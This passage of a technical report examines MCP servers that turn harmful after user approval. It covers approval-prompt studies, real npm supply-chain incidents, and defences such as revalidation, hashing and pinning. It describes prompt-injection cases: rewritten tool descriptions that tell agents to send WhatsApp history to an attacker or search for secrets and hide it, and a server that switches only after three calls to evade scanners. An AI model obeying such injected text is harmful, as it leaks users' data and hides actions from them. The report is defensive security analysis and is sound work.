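Asking people to set rules in advance does not necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. In that group, 148 of the excessive actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of these when prompted. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of a group that had to approve every action separately.

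### What the prompt shows

Better prompts do improve decisions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. They divided the volunteers among four designs:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 16 seconds |
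| The exact arguments as well | 43% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 33% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organized around the combined effect | 24% | 33 seconds |

With only 20 people per design, the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Even the best design let through about a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as the basic prompt, a pace that would be hard to sustain over hundreds of calls a day.

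Some MCP clients make it harder for users to read what they are approving. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven clients in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*. They found that the dialogs in Claude Desktop and Cline contain every argument, but users must scroll sideways to read long values. A client may show a tool's full description on a settings page during setup but not when the agent uses the tool. Five of the seven clients did not check the text from the server for suspicious content.

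In these experiments, an attentive person could find the danger in the request or in the agent's earlier steps. After a behaviour-only change, in which a tool acts differently while its definition stays the same, the danger may not appear in either place. If Harrow's server starts putting a different bank account on invoices, the dialog still shows `send_invoice` with the right customer, amount and currency, so the office could read all of it and have good reasons to approve the call.

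Claude Code's automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, far more than the testers did, but it has a similar limit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that its classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, while a separate probe scans tool results for injected instructions. Neither would have anything to flag if an ordinary call to `send_invoice` returned an ordinary "Invoice 1042 sent".

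Confirmation is more useful when a change affects the request itself. If Harrow rewords its definition so that the model also sends the customer's tax number, a dialog that lists all the arguments gives the office a chance to notice the new one and refuse the call.

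## Cases in which an approved server turned harmful

At least three MCP servers on the npm package registry had clean early releases and a harmful later one, all in the autumn of 2025. Researchers had demonstrated the same kind of change on a test server in April 2025, and in July they reported a flaw in Cursor that allowed it. In August 2026 someone tried, apparently without success, to get a server of this type into public software projects.

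The disclosures do not name anyone who lost data through a changed MCP server. One company had data exposed in the third npm attack but has not said which package caused it.

### The WhatsApp demonstration (April 2025, proof of concept)

Invariant Labs ran this test in Cursor with two servers. One was an ordinary server that connects an assistant to the user's WhatsApp account. The other was a malicious server with a tool that returned a random fact of the day.

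The user approved both the fact server and the WhatsApp server. According to PolicyLayer's *MCP rug pull* (2026), the fact server returned a different description in response to `tools/list` the second time it launched. The new description instructed the agent to send the user's chat history to the attacker's phone number through the WhatsApp server, and Cursor did not ask for approval again. The WhatsApp server never changed, so checking it alone would have revealed nothing wrong.

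No real user lost any messages. The weakness is in any client that remembers an approval without checking later tool definitions against the approved one, so WhatsApp had nothing to fix. PolicyLayer recommends this check, but as of April 2026 its own product did not yet perform it, and PolicyLayer had found no named victim of a changed tool definition.

### MCPoison (July 2025, patched flaw)

A Cursor project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers. Each entry has a name, a command that starts a program on the developer's computer, and the command's arguments. Developers often share the whole project through a repository, so a colleague who can edit the repository can also edit this file.

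Cursor asked users to approve each new MCP entry, but Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that it tied the approval only to the entry's name. The researchers, from the security company Check Point, had a user approve a harmless command, then replaced it with one that gave them remote access to the machine. Cursor ran the new command without prompting the user, and ran it again every time the user opened the project.

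*CVE-2025-54136*, the entry for the flaw from Croatia's response team, CERT.hr, says the attacker first needed either permission to edit a repository branch that the victim was using and that contained an approved server, or the ability to write files on the victim's computer. Someone with either kind of access could probably do damage in other ways, but the flaw made it easier because the victim only had to open the project.

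Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new prompt. Tenable, another security company, reports that nobody exploited the flaw before it was disclosed in August.

Cursor's prompt covers the text of the entry. If the approved command starts a script, someone could edit the script without changing the entry, and Cursor presumably would not show the prompt.

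### postmark-mcp (September 2025, attack on real users)

Postmark is a service that companies use to send email from their software. In September 2025, an outside developer published an npm package called `postmark-mcp`, which let an AI assistant send email through a Postmark account. Koi, the security company that exposed the package, said the developer had taken the code from Postmark's own repository. Postmark called the package an impersonation and said it had not published its own MCP server on npm before the incident. Users who thought they were approving Postmark's tool had therefore approved the outside developer's copy from the start.

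The copy worked properly at first. Koi counts 15 clean versions, from 1.0.0 to 1.0.15, though there would be 16 if the developer released every number. Version 1.0.16 introduced one line of code that added a hidden recipient to outgoing email. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* compared version 1.0.15 with the last version, 1.0.18, and found no other notable difference. The tool definitions stayed the same. The server also kept reporting its version to clients as 1.0.0, so a client that relied on this number would not have noticed any update.

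In the code that Snyk published, only one of the package's two sending tools adds the hidden recipient, and emails built from a template were sent without it, although Koi wrote that the package copied every email. A user who read every confirmation prompt for the affected tool would still have missed the change, because the server added the recipient after the client had sent the call and its reply listed only the recipient the user had chosen.

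The fifteen clean releases of postmark-mcp, which *TrustShiftProbe* cites as a "clean operational history", spanned about two days. Snyk dates the first release to 15 September and the last to 17 September. Version 1.0.16, which ended the clean period, also came out on 17 September, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. Such a short period hardly fits Koi's description of a tool that developers had come to rely on every day.

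The short clean period also limits how many people experienced trust drift, since it affected only those who installed the package in those two days and then received a newer version. Anyone who first installed the latest version after that got the harmful code at once. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, also places the change at version 1.0.16, so PolicyLayer is too broad in treating the whole case as a package that was already compromised at first installation.

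Koi's automated scanner flagged the new version's behaviour, and the company's researchers then found the added line. They contacted the developer, who did not reply but deleted the package. It was gone from npm by 25 September, about eight days after the harmful release.

The number of victims is unknown. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and counted each of those as one organization sending 10 to 50 emails a day:

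`1,500 × 0.20 = 300 organizations`

`300 × (10 to 50) = 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day`

Koi presents this as a guess, and only the first number is a measurement. ThaiCERT reports more than 1,643 downloads in total before the package disappeared. npm's counts include automated downloads and repeated installations, and some of these downloads must have been clean versions. Neither figure shows how many emails reached the hidden address.

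Deleting the package stopped new installations, but the copies already on users' machines kept running. Those users had to uninstall it, replace any passwords or keys that had passed through their email, and search their mail logs for the outside address. Snyk also recommends its scanner MCP-Scan, but acknowledges that this attack used ordinary code rather than text aimed at the model.

### mcp-runcommand-server (September 2025, attack on real users)

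Five days after its first disclosure, Koi reported a second npm package, `mcp-runcommand-server`. The package let an assistant run commands on the user's computer, so anyone who approved it had already given it wide access.

The package was clean when it appeared on 6 September 2025. An update on 30 September added two hidden connections that let the attacker run commands on the computer where it was installed. One opened during installation and the other whenever the server ran. The tool continued to return correct output.

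Koi found the update while scanning package marketplaces. By then the package had hundreds of installs, but Koi names no victim, and someone who had installed the clean version was at risk only after updating. The package was harmless for more than three weeks before the update, so it is a better example than `postmark-mcp` of an attacker who waits for trust to build.

Because the connection opened during installation, a reviewer who installed the new version just to test it would already have given the attacker access. It is safer to read the package without installing it, or to install it on an isolated machine.

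Koi identified the affected versions as 1.0.6 and later. It also published the attacker's network address so that companies could search for connections to it. Removing the package may not be enough, because an attacker with this much access could have installed something else in the meantime.

Other malicious MCP servers have been found since, though they are not necessarily cases of drift. JFrog's *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI* links three more packages to the same attacker's address. The documentation for one says that it connects to a remote address when it starts, so it was already harmful when users approved it. Koi's *GlassWorm Strikes Again* reports that GlassWorm, malware that had spread through code-editor extensions since October 2025, later reached MCP servers. An infected server counts as drift only if users had approved it before the infection.

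### Postman's official server (November 2025, attack on real users)

In November 2025, a self-spreading worm published infected versions of 17 npm packages belonging to Postman, a company that makes software for building and testing APIs and is unrelated to Postmark. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) shows that the infected releases included versions 2.4.10 to 2.4.12 of Postman's official MCP server. Users had chosen the right publisher, but the harmful update came through that publisher's own account.

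Chehab, in *Root Cause Analysis*, Postman's account of the incident, gives this sequence in Pacific time:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 November, 16:03 | The worm infects outside packages that some Postman services depend on |
| 21:00 | An automated Postman build downloads them, and the worm uses a publishing token it finds there |
| Next 15 minutes | The worm publishes three infected versions of each of the 17 packages |
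| 24 November, 00:04 | Postman staff report unusual publishing activity |
| 00:31 | Postman identifies the stolen token and revokes the account's access |
| 02:11 | Postman removes 13 of the packages |
| 07:56 | npm removes the remaining infected versions |

Two weaknesses made this possible. The build accepted the infected releases because it lacked a proper lockfile, which records the exact version of every dependency. Anyone with the token could also publish new versions of the 17 packages without a second proof of identity.

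Chehab puts the exposure at about six hours. Postman's first notice, *Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm supply-chain attack* (Chehab, 2025), gave 3:30 a.m. for the last removal, but the later timeline implies nearly eleven hours of exposure. Postman could not remove four of the packages itself because other public packages depended on them, and it has not said whether the MCP server was one of the four.

According to OSV, the worm steals passwords and tokens, posts them on GitHub, and may delete the user's home directory. Postman reported no effect on its own or its customers' data. But NowSecure (2025), a company that tests the security of mobile apps, discovered on 26 November that tainted packages had compromised data from its build systems. It traced the incident to the attack on Postman, and found no unauthorized activity connected with the exposed data in its access logs.

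Postman then limited publishing rights to four administrators, required two-factor authentication, and adopted a system that accepts a release only from the package's designated build process. It also plans to make its builds wait before accepting new versions of dependencies. A one-day wait would have protected users from these infected releases, but not from `postmark-mcp` 1.0.16, which stayed on npm for about eight days. Checking a public list of malicious packages would not have protected the first people to update, because OSV published its entry for the MCP server at 8:31 a.m. Pacific time, about half an hour after npm removed the last infected version.

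### Deadbugz (August 2026, attempted attack on real users)

On 10 August 2026, one GitHub account sent 23 pull requests (proposed changes) to unrelated AI and developer-tool projects within 74 minutes. Fogel (2026) found in the Pillar Security report *Deadbugz* that 17 would have added a remote MCP server called `productivity-suite` to the project's configuration. Four pointed to a hidden script on the user's computer, and two were submissions to directories.

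The server offered one tool for formatting text and another for summarizing it. Both tools worked normally at first, while the server counted each client's calls. After the third call, the server returned different text when the client requested the tool list or a prompt template. The new text contained instructions for the agent to search the user's computer for login keys and other secrets and to hide the search from the user.

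The server's code never changed. It contained the harmful text and the counter from the start, so this is a real example of the server that behaves well for N calls, where N is three. A reviewer who read the public source code could have found both the text and the counter.

A brief test would have missed the harmful tool descriptions. The server kept a separate count for each client, so a scanner that connected as a new client and only requested the tool list would have received the harmless version every time. The comparison has to use the definitions that the working client receives and continue after the first few calls. A client that kept its original list would not have received the new descriptions either, but the server declared support for change notifications, which can prompt a client to reload the list.

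Pillar's researchers confirmed the switch by sending harmless text to the live server. When Fogel published the findings on 12 August, 19 of the pull requests were closed and four were still open. GitHub showed none as merged, though a maintainer could have copied a change by hand. Fogel reports no victim and no stolen credentials, so nobody is known to have approved this server.

Users were advised to block the server's address and undo any configuration change that had added it. Fogel also wants clients to ask for approval again whenever an approved server's tool definitions change.

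### Openings for takeover among 15,465 public servers

The three attacks on real users all came through npm, where researchers can download two versions of a package and compare them. Remote servers leave no such copies, so they may be missing from the known attacks mainly because changes to them are harder to detect.

*Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article in The Hacker News by a researcher at the security vendor OX Security, examined where public servers run. OX collected 15,465 servers from five registries and reduced them to 5,095 distinct hostnames (the part of a web address that identifies the machine or service). The counts marked "about" below are calculated from the article's percentages.

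| Finding | Share of hostnames | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted outside the United States | 15.6% | About 795 |
| No longer lead to any machine | 2.3% | About 117 |
| On an expired domain that anyone can register | 0.1% | 6 |
| Run through a consumer tunnel | 0.45% | About 23 |

OX does not report that anyone has used these openings for a takeover. The six expired domains are the most direct opening, because anyone could register one for $4 to $12 a year and then receive requests from every agent still set up to call the old server. The other dead hostnames mostly cause calls to fail.

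A consumer tunnel gives a program on a private computer a public web address. OX concludes that these servers run on personal machines, probably on home networks. The owner of such a server may be honest, but the server is only as secure as the owner's computer. A company that approved it from a registry listing might have expected it to run in a data centre.

OX also warns that a remote server can run entirely different code from what is in its public repository, but gives no figure for how often this happens. According to The Hacker News article, an operator can start on a US address and later send the traffic elsewhere, so a company that checked the location once might not know where its data now goes.

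The percentages describe hostnames, and several servers can share one. They do not show what share of the 15,465 servers has each weakness.

### Which part changed in each case

The table shows which of the five parts of an approval (definition, code, address, operator and behaviour) changed in each case. For Deadbugz, it shows what would have changed for a user who had approved the server.

| Case | What changed | Check that would have shown it |
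|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp demonstration | Tool definition | Compare the definition with the approved copy at each launch |
| MCPoison | Code, through the command that starts it | Compare the command and arguments with the approved ones |
| `postmark-mcp` | Code and behaviour | Compare versions before updating, or search mail logs for unknown recipients |
| `mcp-runcommand-server` | Code and behaviour | Compare versions without installing them, or watch for unexpected connections |
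| Postman's server | Operator for a few hours, code and behaviour | Compare versions without installing them |
| Deadbugz | Tool definition | Compare the definition again during use, after the third call |

Comparing tool definitions would have worked in the WhatsApp demonstration and against Deadbugz, but it would have missed `postmark-mcp` and probably the other two npm attacks. Pinning a clean version would have protected users in all three npm attacks. Someone who first installed `postmark-mcp` on 18 September and pinned that version would have kept the harmful code.

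The network address did not change in any of these attacks. It would also stay the same if one of the six expired domains were bought by a stranger, who could copy the old tool definitions word for word. A recent registration date in the domain's public record would be one of the few visible signs of the sale.

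## How often servers change, and when to check them again

Only a few known attacks came through a server that changed after approval, but changes of all kinds are common. Four studies from 2026 measured these changes, with headline figures ranging from 3.3% to 54.6%. The figures differ mainly because the researchers compared different parts of a server, in different populations and over different periods. Anyone deciding how often to recheck an approved server needs to know what each figure measures.

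### Changes in the official registry

In August 2026, Kraishan downloaded the whole official registry, which then held 21,643 servers and 72,606 published versions. The oldest version was eleven months old. Only the 8,900 servers with more than one published version could show a change. Kraishan compared each of their versions with the next in three fields: the description, the packages and the remote addresses.

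| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Any change in the three fields | 4,547 | 51.1% |
| A silent change | About 3,612 | 40.6% |
| Description reworded | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Package added | 991 | 11.1% |
| Package removed | 840 | 9.4% |
| Remote address moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

A server can appear in several rows. "Silent" covers any change of description or destination under the same identifiers, so even a corrected spelling counts. The 370 moves to another host matter more, because an agent's requests then go to a different machine. Servers with many versions, including one with 1,159, did not inflate the figure. It changed by less than 0.05 percentage points when Kraishan limited each server to 20 comparisons.

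Each of the 72,606 records in Kraishan's census has a short description of the whole server but no tool definitions. The census therefore counts some changes that never reach a model, and it misses every change an operator makes to a tool without publishing a new record.

Kraishan also fetched source code for 14,353 servers, searched the tool definitions in it for hidden instructions, and found none. This puts the share of servers with hidden instructions below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. That limit is probably too low, because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. The same formula applied to those alone gives about 0.09%. The search could also have missed disguised instructions, and a remote server may run code that differs from the code in its repository. Still, crude tool poisoning is clearly rare in the registry.

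Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. This median leaves out every server that never changed, and many users install a server long after its first release. Kraishan therefore goes too far in concluding that a review at installation is typically out of date the same day. More likely, the median is zero because developers often fix mistakes within hours of publishing.

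Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry over time. The study uses 120 snapshots from 30 April to 28 July 2026, a span of 88.6 days in which the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 servers. In all, 19,099 different names appeared. For every server in every snapshot, Bharti computed one hash of the whole record and one of the description alone. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes when the text does. Bharti then took the servers listed on a given day and counted how many had changed some time later:

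| Days later | Any field changed | Description changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 11.9% | 3.3% |
| 60 | 16.3% | 5.5% |
| 89 | 19.1% | 6.9% |

The 30-day figure for changes to any field is the most reliable, because three periods that did not overlap gave similar results: 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3%. The 89-day figures are based on the registry as it was in early May, when it was small. Bharti runs a commercial scanner of MCP servers, but anyone can recompute these shares from the published data.

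New servers change most often. Bharti counted 38.0 changes per 1,000 server-days in a server's first week and 6.9 in its tenth. Part of that drop comes from a changing mix of servers, but among the 5,594 servers that Bharti could follow for all ten weeks, the rate still fell from 20.2 to 6.9. It therefore makes sense to check recently published servers more often at first. The registry's publication date is for the latest version, so a reviewer has to look up the first version to find a server's age.

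### Why 1.5% a day does not make 36% a month

On a typical day, 1.465% of the servers in the registry changed their records. If every server had that same chance every day, the share that changed within 30 days would be:

`1 − (1 − 0.01465)^30 = 0.358`

That is 35.8%, three times the 11.9% that Bharti measured. Over 89 days the formula gives 73.1%, against a measured 19.1%.

The formula treats every server as equally likely to change, but in practice the same servers change repeatedly. Suppose 950 of a registry's 1,000 servers never change, and the other 50 each have a 30% chance of changing on any day. On average, 15 servers (1.5%) change per day, so the formula predicts that about 36% will have changed after a month. The true share is 5%, because practically all of the 50 will have changed and none of the other 950 will have.

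Changes in the real registry are also concentrated in a few servers, but less extremely. Of the 18,748 servers that Bharti could follow across at least ten intervals between snapshots, 75.2% never changed. The 5% that changed most often accounted for 61% of all changes. The 4,652 servers that did change did so 15,805 times in total, an average of 3.4 times each.

Suppose the architecture office uses 20 typical registry servers. After 30 days, an average of 2.4 of their records will differ from the approved versions (20 × 11.9%). If the office reviewed every change as it happened, it would do about 8.8 reviews in that month (20 × 1.465% × 30), because servers that change often need several reviews. The 2.4 is the number of approvals that have gone out of date, and the 8.8 is the number of reviews needed to keep them current, while the compounded 35.8% measures neither.

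### Changes in the tools themselves

For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers from npm and compared their tool definitions. Of the tools in the servers' first versions, 54.6% had changed (32.5%) or disappeared (22.1%) by the latest version. The most common changes between versions were reworded tool descriptions and new tools.

The text that a model reads therefore seems to change much more than the registry's blurbs do. But the 54.6% figure covers each server's whole history, however long, so it is not a rate. The servers averaged 18 published versions each. The researchers began with 1,461 packages and dropped those they could not run, which probably favoured well-maintained projects with frequent releases. A user who installed one version and kept it would have seen none of these changes in the package.

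Honest updates can also disrupt an agent's work. Liu and colleagues had a language model write updated versions of 123 servers, imitating the changes they had observed, and then tested several AI models on the same tasks with the old and new versions. With the new versions, GPT-5.4 scored 13.7% lower and Claude Sonnet 4.6 14.4% lower. So the office has a reason to check a changed tool even if it trusts Harrow completely.

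Remote servers also stop working. Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 remote addresses from the hosting platform Smithery once a week. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth, which they attribute mainly to failed updates.

Servers in the official registry did better in a later test. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) contacted the same random sample of 1,000 remote servers on 24 October and 24 November 2026. The number they could not reach rose from 40 to 119, and 47 of those 119 shared one host. The registry still listed the same address for 984 of the servers and a different one for six. So a listed address rarely changes within a month, though the program running there may change.

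Chen and colleagues compared what tools returned over 77 days. They repeated the recorded requests from the 59-tool census described earlier eleven times, with the servers' version numbers fixed. Seven tools, or 11.9%, gave answers that differed by more than their normal variation. This percentage matches Bharti's 30-day figure by coincidence. The seven were three weather tools, the three tools whose error messages changed after a reinstall, and the Amazon documentation tool. The researchers found no sign of malice in any of them. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports a similar cause of change in tests by the security company Corelight, where servers with fixed versions silently fetched new dependencies.

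The error messages changed only once, so a single check after the reinstall would have found the new ones. The Amazon tool changed gradually, from 0.10 on the researchers' scale after one day to 0.54 after 22 days and later to the maximum of 1, so only repeated checks could show how far it had changed.

This census is too small to give a general rate. Even if the 59 tools were a random sample, the true share of tools that change could be anywhere from about 6% to 23%. The sample was not random, because the researchers chose read-only servers that needed no login, partly by reputation and downloads. Eighteen of the tools returned only errors from the start, so the researchers could not have detected changes in how those tools work. They also excluded three apparent changes as measurement errors. In one case, somebody had renamed a folder on the test computer, and a file tool correctly reported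 the new location. An office that compares tools' answers over time will get similar false alarms from changes on its own machines.

### How the figures fit together

| Study | What the researchers compared | Which servers or tools | Period | Share changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Three registry fields | 8,900 servers with several versions | Up to eleven months | 51.1% |
| Bharti | Whole registry record | All servers listed on a given day | 30 days | 11.9% |
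| Bharti | Registry description | All servers listed on a given day | 30 days | 3.3% |
| Liu and colleagues | Tool definitions | Tools in the first versions of 515 npm servers | First to latest version | 54.6% |
| Chen and colleagues | Answers to fixed requests | 59 tools on 16 servers | 77 days | 11.9% |

Kraishan and Bharti studied the same registry, and much of the gap between their results comes from using different denominators. Kraishan's census found 4,547 changed servers, which is 51.1% of those with several versions but only 21% of all 21,643. Bharti found that 24.8% of servers changed at least once during the 88.6 days, counting those that joined partway through. Bharti also counts a new version number as a change, which Kraishan does not, and Kraishan's records go back further. Both datasets suggest that at least three quarters of registry entries had not changed.

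None of these figures gives the chance that a tool like `send_invoice` has changed since March. The registry studies cover the wrong text, the npm comparison does not record how much time passed between versions, and the census of answers includes too few tools. Bharti thinks nobody has yet collected the data needed to set an interval for re-scanning live tools. For now, the office can assume that a few of its 20 servers will change in some way each month, and that most of these changes will be harmless.

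### Whether silent change is a warning sign

If servers that change were also more likely to have security problems, the office could at least check those servers first. Kraishan found that servers with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding from the code scanner.

Odds are the number of servers with a finding divided by the number without one. In a made-up example, 10 of 100 unchanged servers have a finding, so their odds are 10/90, or 0.11. Multiplying those odds by 2.96 gives 0.33, which corresponds to about 25 servers in 100. Nearly tripling the odds in this example therefore raises the share of servers with a finding by a factor of about 2.5.

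Kraishan calculated the ratio from 6,699 servers, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.56 to 3.42, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The comparison cannot show that silent changes cause flaws, or the reverse. It also did not adjust for the amount of code or the number of versions. A scanner has more places to find flaws in a larger program, and aTool description has more opportunities to change in a server with more versions. Kraishan's explanation is that loosely run projects tend to have both problems.

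The link also has little to do with rug pulls. Of the 1,599 servers with a high-severity finding, 1,373 had a network connection without proper access control, which is more often careless than malicious. When Kraishan checked a sample of the scanner's findings by hand, only 56% were real. Anyone can see a silent change in the registry, and it is a reason to look at that server's code sooner, but it is not evidence that the operator is dishonest.

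### Choosing when to check again

Revalidation means checking an approved server again. The office could do this each time its client connects, on a fixed schedule, or whenever a stored hash no longer matches. A company that watches thousands of servers might instead focus on those that have changed before.

Checking a server at each connection is simple when the connection has a clear start. The July 2026 version of MCP removed the opening handshake, but most servers have not adopted that version. In November, Wang and colleagues could identify the protocol generation of 549 of their 1,000 servers without logging in, and 400 of those supported only the old handshake. For newer servers, the natural time to check is whenever the client fetches the tool list. Servers built with the official Python kit mark their lists as already expired by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching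 hints*, so a client has good reason to fetch a new copy when it next needs one.

A client that checks a server's tool list again can still receive an old or incomplete list. The Model Context Protocol caching rules allow a shared gateway to store any list the server marks as public and serve it to any user, so the client may be checking the gateway's copy. Long lists arrive in pages, each with its own expiry time, and the rules do not guarantee that the pages are consistent with each other. To get a consistent list, a client should fetch all the pages again, starting from the first.

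Even a current list may not describe the program that handles the call. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example from GitHub's MCP server. If a request to create a repository omits the privacy setting, version 1.4.0 creates a private repository and version 1.3.0 creates a public one. If a model omits the setting after reading the 1.4.0 definition, the user's code becomes public if the operator has since gone back to 1.3.0 or the request reaches a machine still running it. The same study found two releases of a reference server for Git that shared the relevant definition but handled the same call differently, so comparing definitions would not have revealed the update.

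Scheduled checks are useful when the agent rarely calls a server or when a check is too slow to run before every call. The caching rules require that clients fetching the tool list on a schedule vary the timing at random and fetch less often after failures. A check that gets no answer has to count as unfinished, or an operator could pass it by switching the server off.

Checking that a server's name is still listed is also not enough, because a name can vanish from the registry and return with a different record. Bharti recorded 778 cases in which a name vanished and later returned. The record had changed in 43 of them, and the description had changed in 12. Most of the other disappearances were probably brief technical faults.

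A hash trigger limits the review to text that has changed. The client stores a hash of each approved definition, computes a new one whenever it fetches the list, and holds back the tool if the two differ. The work then depends on how often operators edit their text and on which edits require a person. Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, counted the approvals that four rules would have required across 604 releases of 39 public servers:

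| When the user must approve an existing tool again | Approvals |
|---|---|
| Any change to the input schema or a description | 2,004 |
| Any change to the input schema | 1,197 |
| The new schema may allow more than the old one | 645 |
| The new schema is incompatible with the old one | 617 |

The strictest rule would have produced more than three approvals per release, adding to approval fatigue. The rule based on compatibility requires fewer approvals but lets important changes through. If Harrow added an optional `bcc` field to `send_invoice`, the new schema would be compatible because every old call would still work, but the tool could now send invoices to someone else. Banerjee found at least 76 changes that added or widened an argument with this kind of authority.

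Asking people only when a schema may allow more is about as burdensome as the compatibility rule, and it is safer. But it covers only the schema, so it would have missed the reworded descriptions in the WhatsApp demonstration and Deadbugz. A reasonable compromise would be to show people every schema that allows more and have software screen reworded descriptions before the model reads them.

### Why ranking by past change misses most changes

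A registry or scanning company may have too many servers for frequent full reviews. It could instead re-check the servers that have changed most often, but in Bharti's test this missed about four in five of the servers that changed later. Bharti ranked servers on their changes during the first 44 days, and the top 5% included 19.3% of the previously seen servers whose descriptions later changed. With 60 days of history, the top 5% included 21.5%. A random 5% would have included about 5%.

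Past change is in fact a good predictor for an individual server. In a comparison of two halves of the study period, 13.8% of the servers that had reworded their description did so again, against 2.8% of the others. The trouble is how few servers have such a history. After 44 days, only 613 of 12,193 servers, or 5.0%, had reworded their description even once. Applied to 1,000 servers, the rates give roughly this:

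| Description history | Servers | Later change | Number that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed before | 50 | 13.8% | About 7 |
| Never changed before | 950 | 2.8% | About 27 |

Checking only the 50 servers with a history finds about 7 of the 34 changes, close to the 20% that Bharti measured. Each of the other 950 is one-fifth as likely to change, but there are so many of them that they account for most of the changes.

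A bigger budget does not solve this, because once the company has checked every server with a recorded description change, the ranking cannot order the rest. At a budget of 10%, about half the checks already go to servers with no recorded change. Ranking by changes per interval observed, which is fairer to newer servers, gave almost the same coverage.

About half of the servers that changed later had joined the registry after Bharti made the ranking, so it could not include them. Counting these new servers makes the result worse, because the top 5% of the ranking then includes only about 9% to 12% of all servers whose description changed. New servers are also the ones that change most.

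Bharti therefore recommends a hash trigger together with a regular sweep of the whole registry. In the last 30 days of the study, about 39 descriptions changed per day, or 2 in every 1,000 servers, so re-checking each one as it changed would have been cheap. A sweep costs more because most of the text it covers has not changed:

| Full sweep of 18,966 servers | Re-checks per day |
|---|---|
| Every week | About 2,700 |
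| Every month | About 630 |

The sweep reaches new servers and limits how long a missed trigger can go unnoticed. Of the 18,543 live verdicts from Bharti's own scanner, 747 concerned a description that the registry no longer published. In 379 of these cases, the description was already out of date when the scanner assessed it, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry. A trigger that read the same copy would also have missed those changes.

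These results concern companies that screen short registry descriptions for thousands of servers. An office with 20 servers can check every tool definition for changes each time its client fetches one, so it doesn't need to rank them.

### How many calls a delayed check exposes

A check every T days leaves a gap in which an agent can use a harmful server. If the harm starts at a random moment between two checks and the next check catches it, the harm lasts between 0 and T days, or T/2 on average. For an agent that makes c calls a day:

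`average calls exposed = c × T / 2`

Suppose one of Harrow's larger customers makes 40 calls a day. With weekly checks, harm lasts 3.5 days on average and affects 140 calls.

| Time between checks | Calls exposed on average | Calls exposed at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 20 | 40 |
| 7 days | 140 | 280 |
| 30 days | 600 | 1,200 |

The worst case is realistic if the operator knows the schedule, because they can then start just after a check. The customer could instead check at a random moment in each calendar week. An operator who knew this rule but could not recognize the checks would do best to start in the middle of a week, and would reach 175 calls on average rather than 280. Because the lower figure assumes the operator can't recognize the checks, checks of a remote server should look like the client's normal traffic.

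The formula also assumes that the harm stops as soon as the check finds it. If someone takes two days to read the alert, the average rises from 140 calls to 220. A host can avoid this delay by blocking the tool automatically, but this also interrupts work after harmless updates.

Brief attacks are easy to miss. Suppose a remote server misbehaves for eleven hours, about as long as the last infected Postman releases stayed on npm, and then returns to normal. A weekly check would have about a 6.5% chance of falling within those hours (11 of 168). A check after that would find nothing wrong unless the server had left a trace.

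Most important, the calculation assumes that the check can detect the change. If each check has an independent chance d of doing so, the average becomes:

`average days exposed = T × (1/d − 1/2)`

With d = 1 this is T/2 again. A weekly check that detects the harm half the time leaves it undetected for 10.5 days on average, or 420 calls. A daily check that detects it only one time in four leaves it undetected for 3.5 days, or 140 calls, the same as a perfect weekly check. Frequent weak checks can therefore replace a rare thorough one, but only if each has some chance of detecting the harm. Comparing tool definitions cannot detect a behaviour-only change, however often the office does it.

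## Version pins, hashes and signatures

A pin is a stored version number or hash that later copies must match. If a tool differs from the one the office approved, the pin can trigger a warning, like the one SSH shows when a server's key changes. A digital signature identifies who published a copy. Several designs for MCP combine pins and signatures, but these cover only text and files, so a remote server's code can change while the server still passes every check.

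### How a client pins a tool definition

To pin `send_invoice`, the office's client would take these steps:

1. Request the tool list and find the definition of `send_invoice`.
2. Rewrite the definition's JSON in a standard form.
3. Compute a hash of the result.
4. Store the hash and a copy of the definition when the office approves the tool.
5. Repeat the first three steps at every later fetch, and compare the new hash with the stored one.
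6. If the two differ, hold the tool back, then either block it or ask the office to approve the new definition.

The standard form prevents false alarms, because a server can send the same JSON with its fields in another order or with extra spaces. The pinning tool described in mcp-warden's *What is an MCP rug pull?* uses RFC 8785, a published standard that sorts the field names and removes optional spaces. Harrow's definition then becomes a single line, split here to fit the page:

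```
{"description":"Create an invoice and email it to a customer.",
"inputSchema":{"properties":{"amount":{"type":"number"},
"currency":{"type":"string"},"customer_email":{"type":"string"}},
"required":["customer_email","amount","currency"],"type":"object"},
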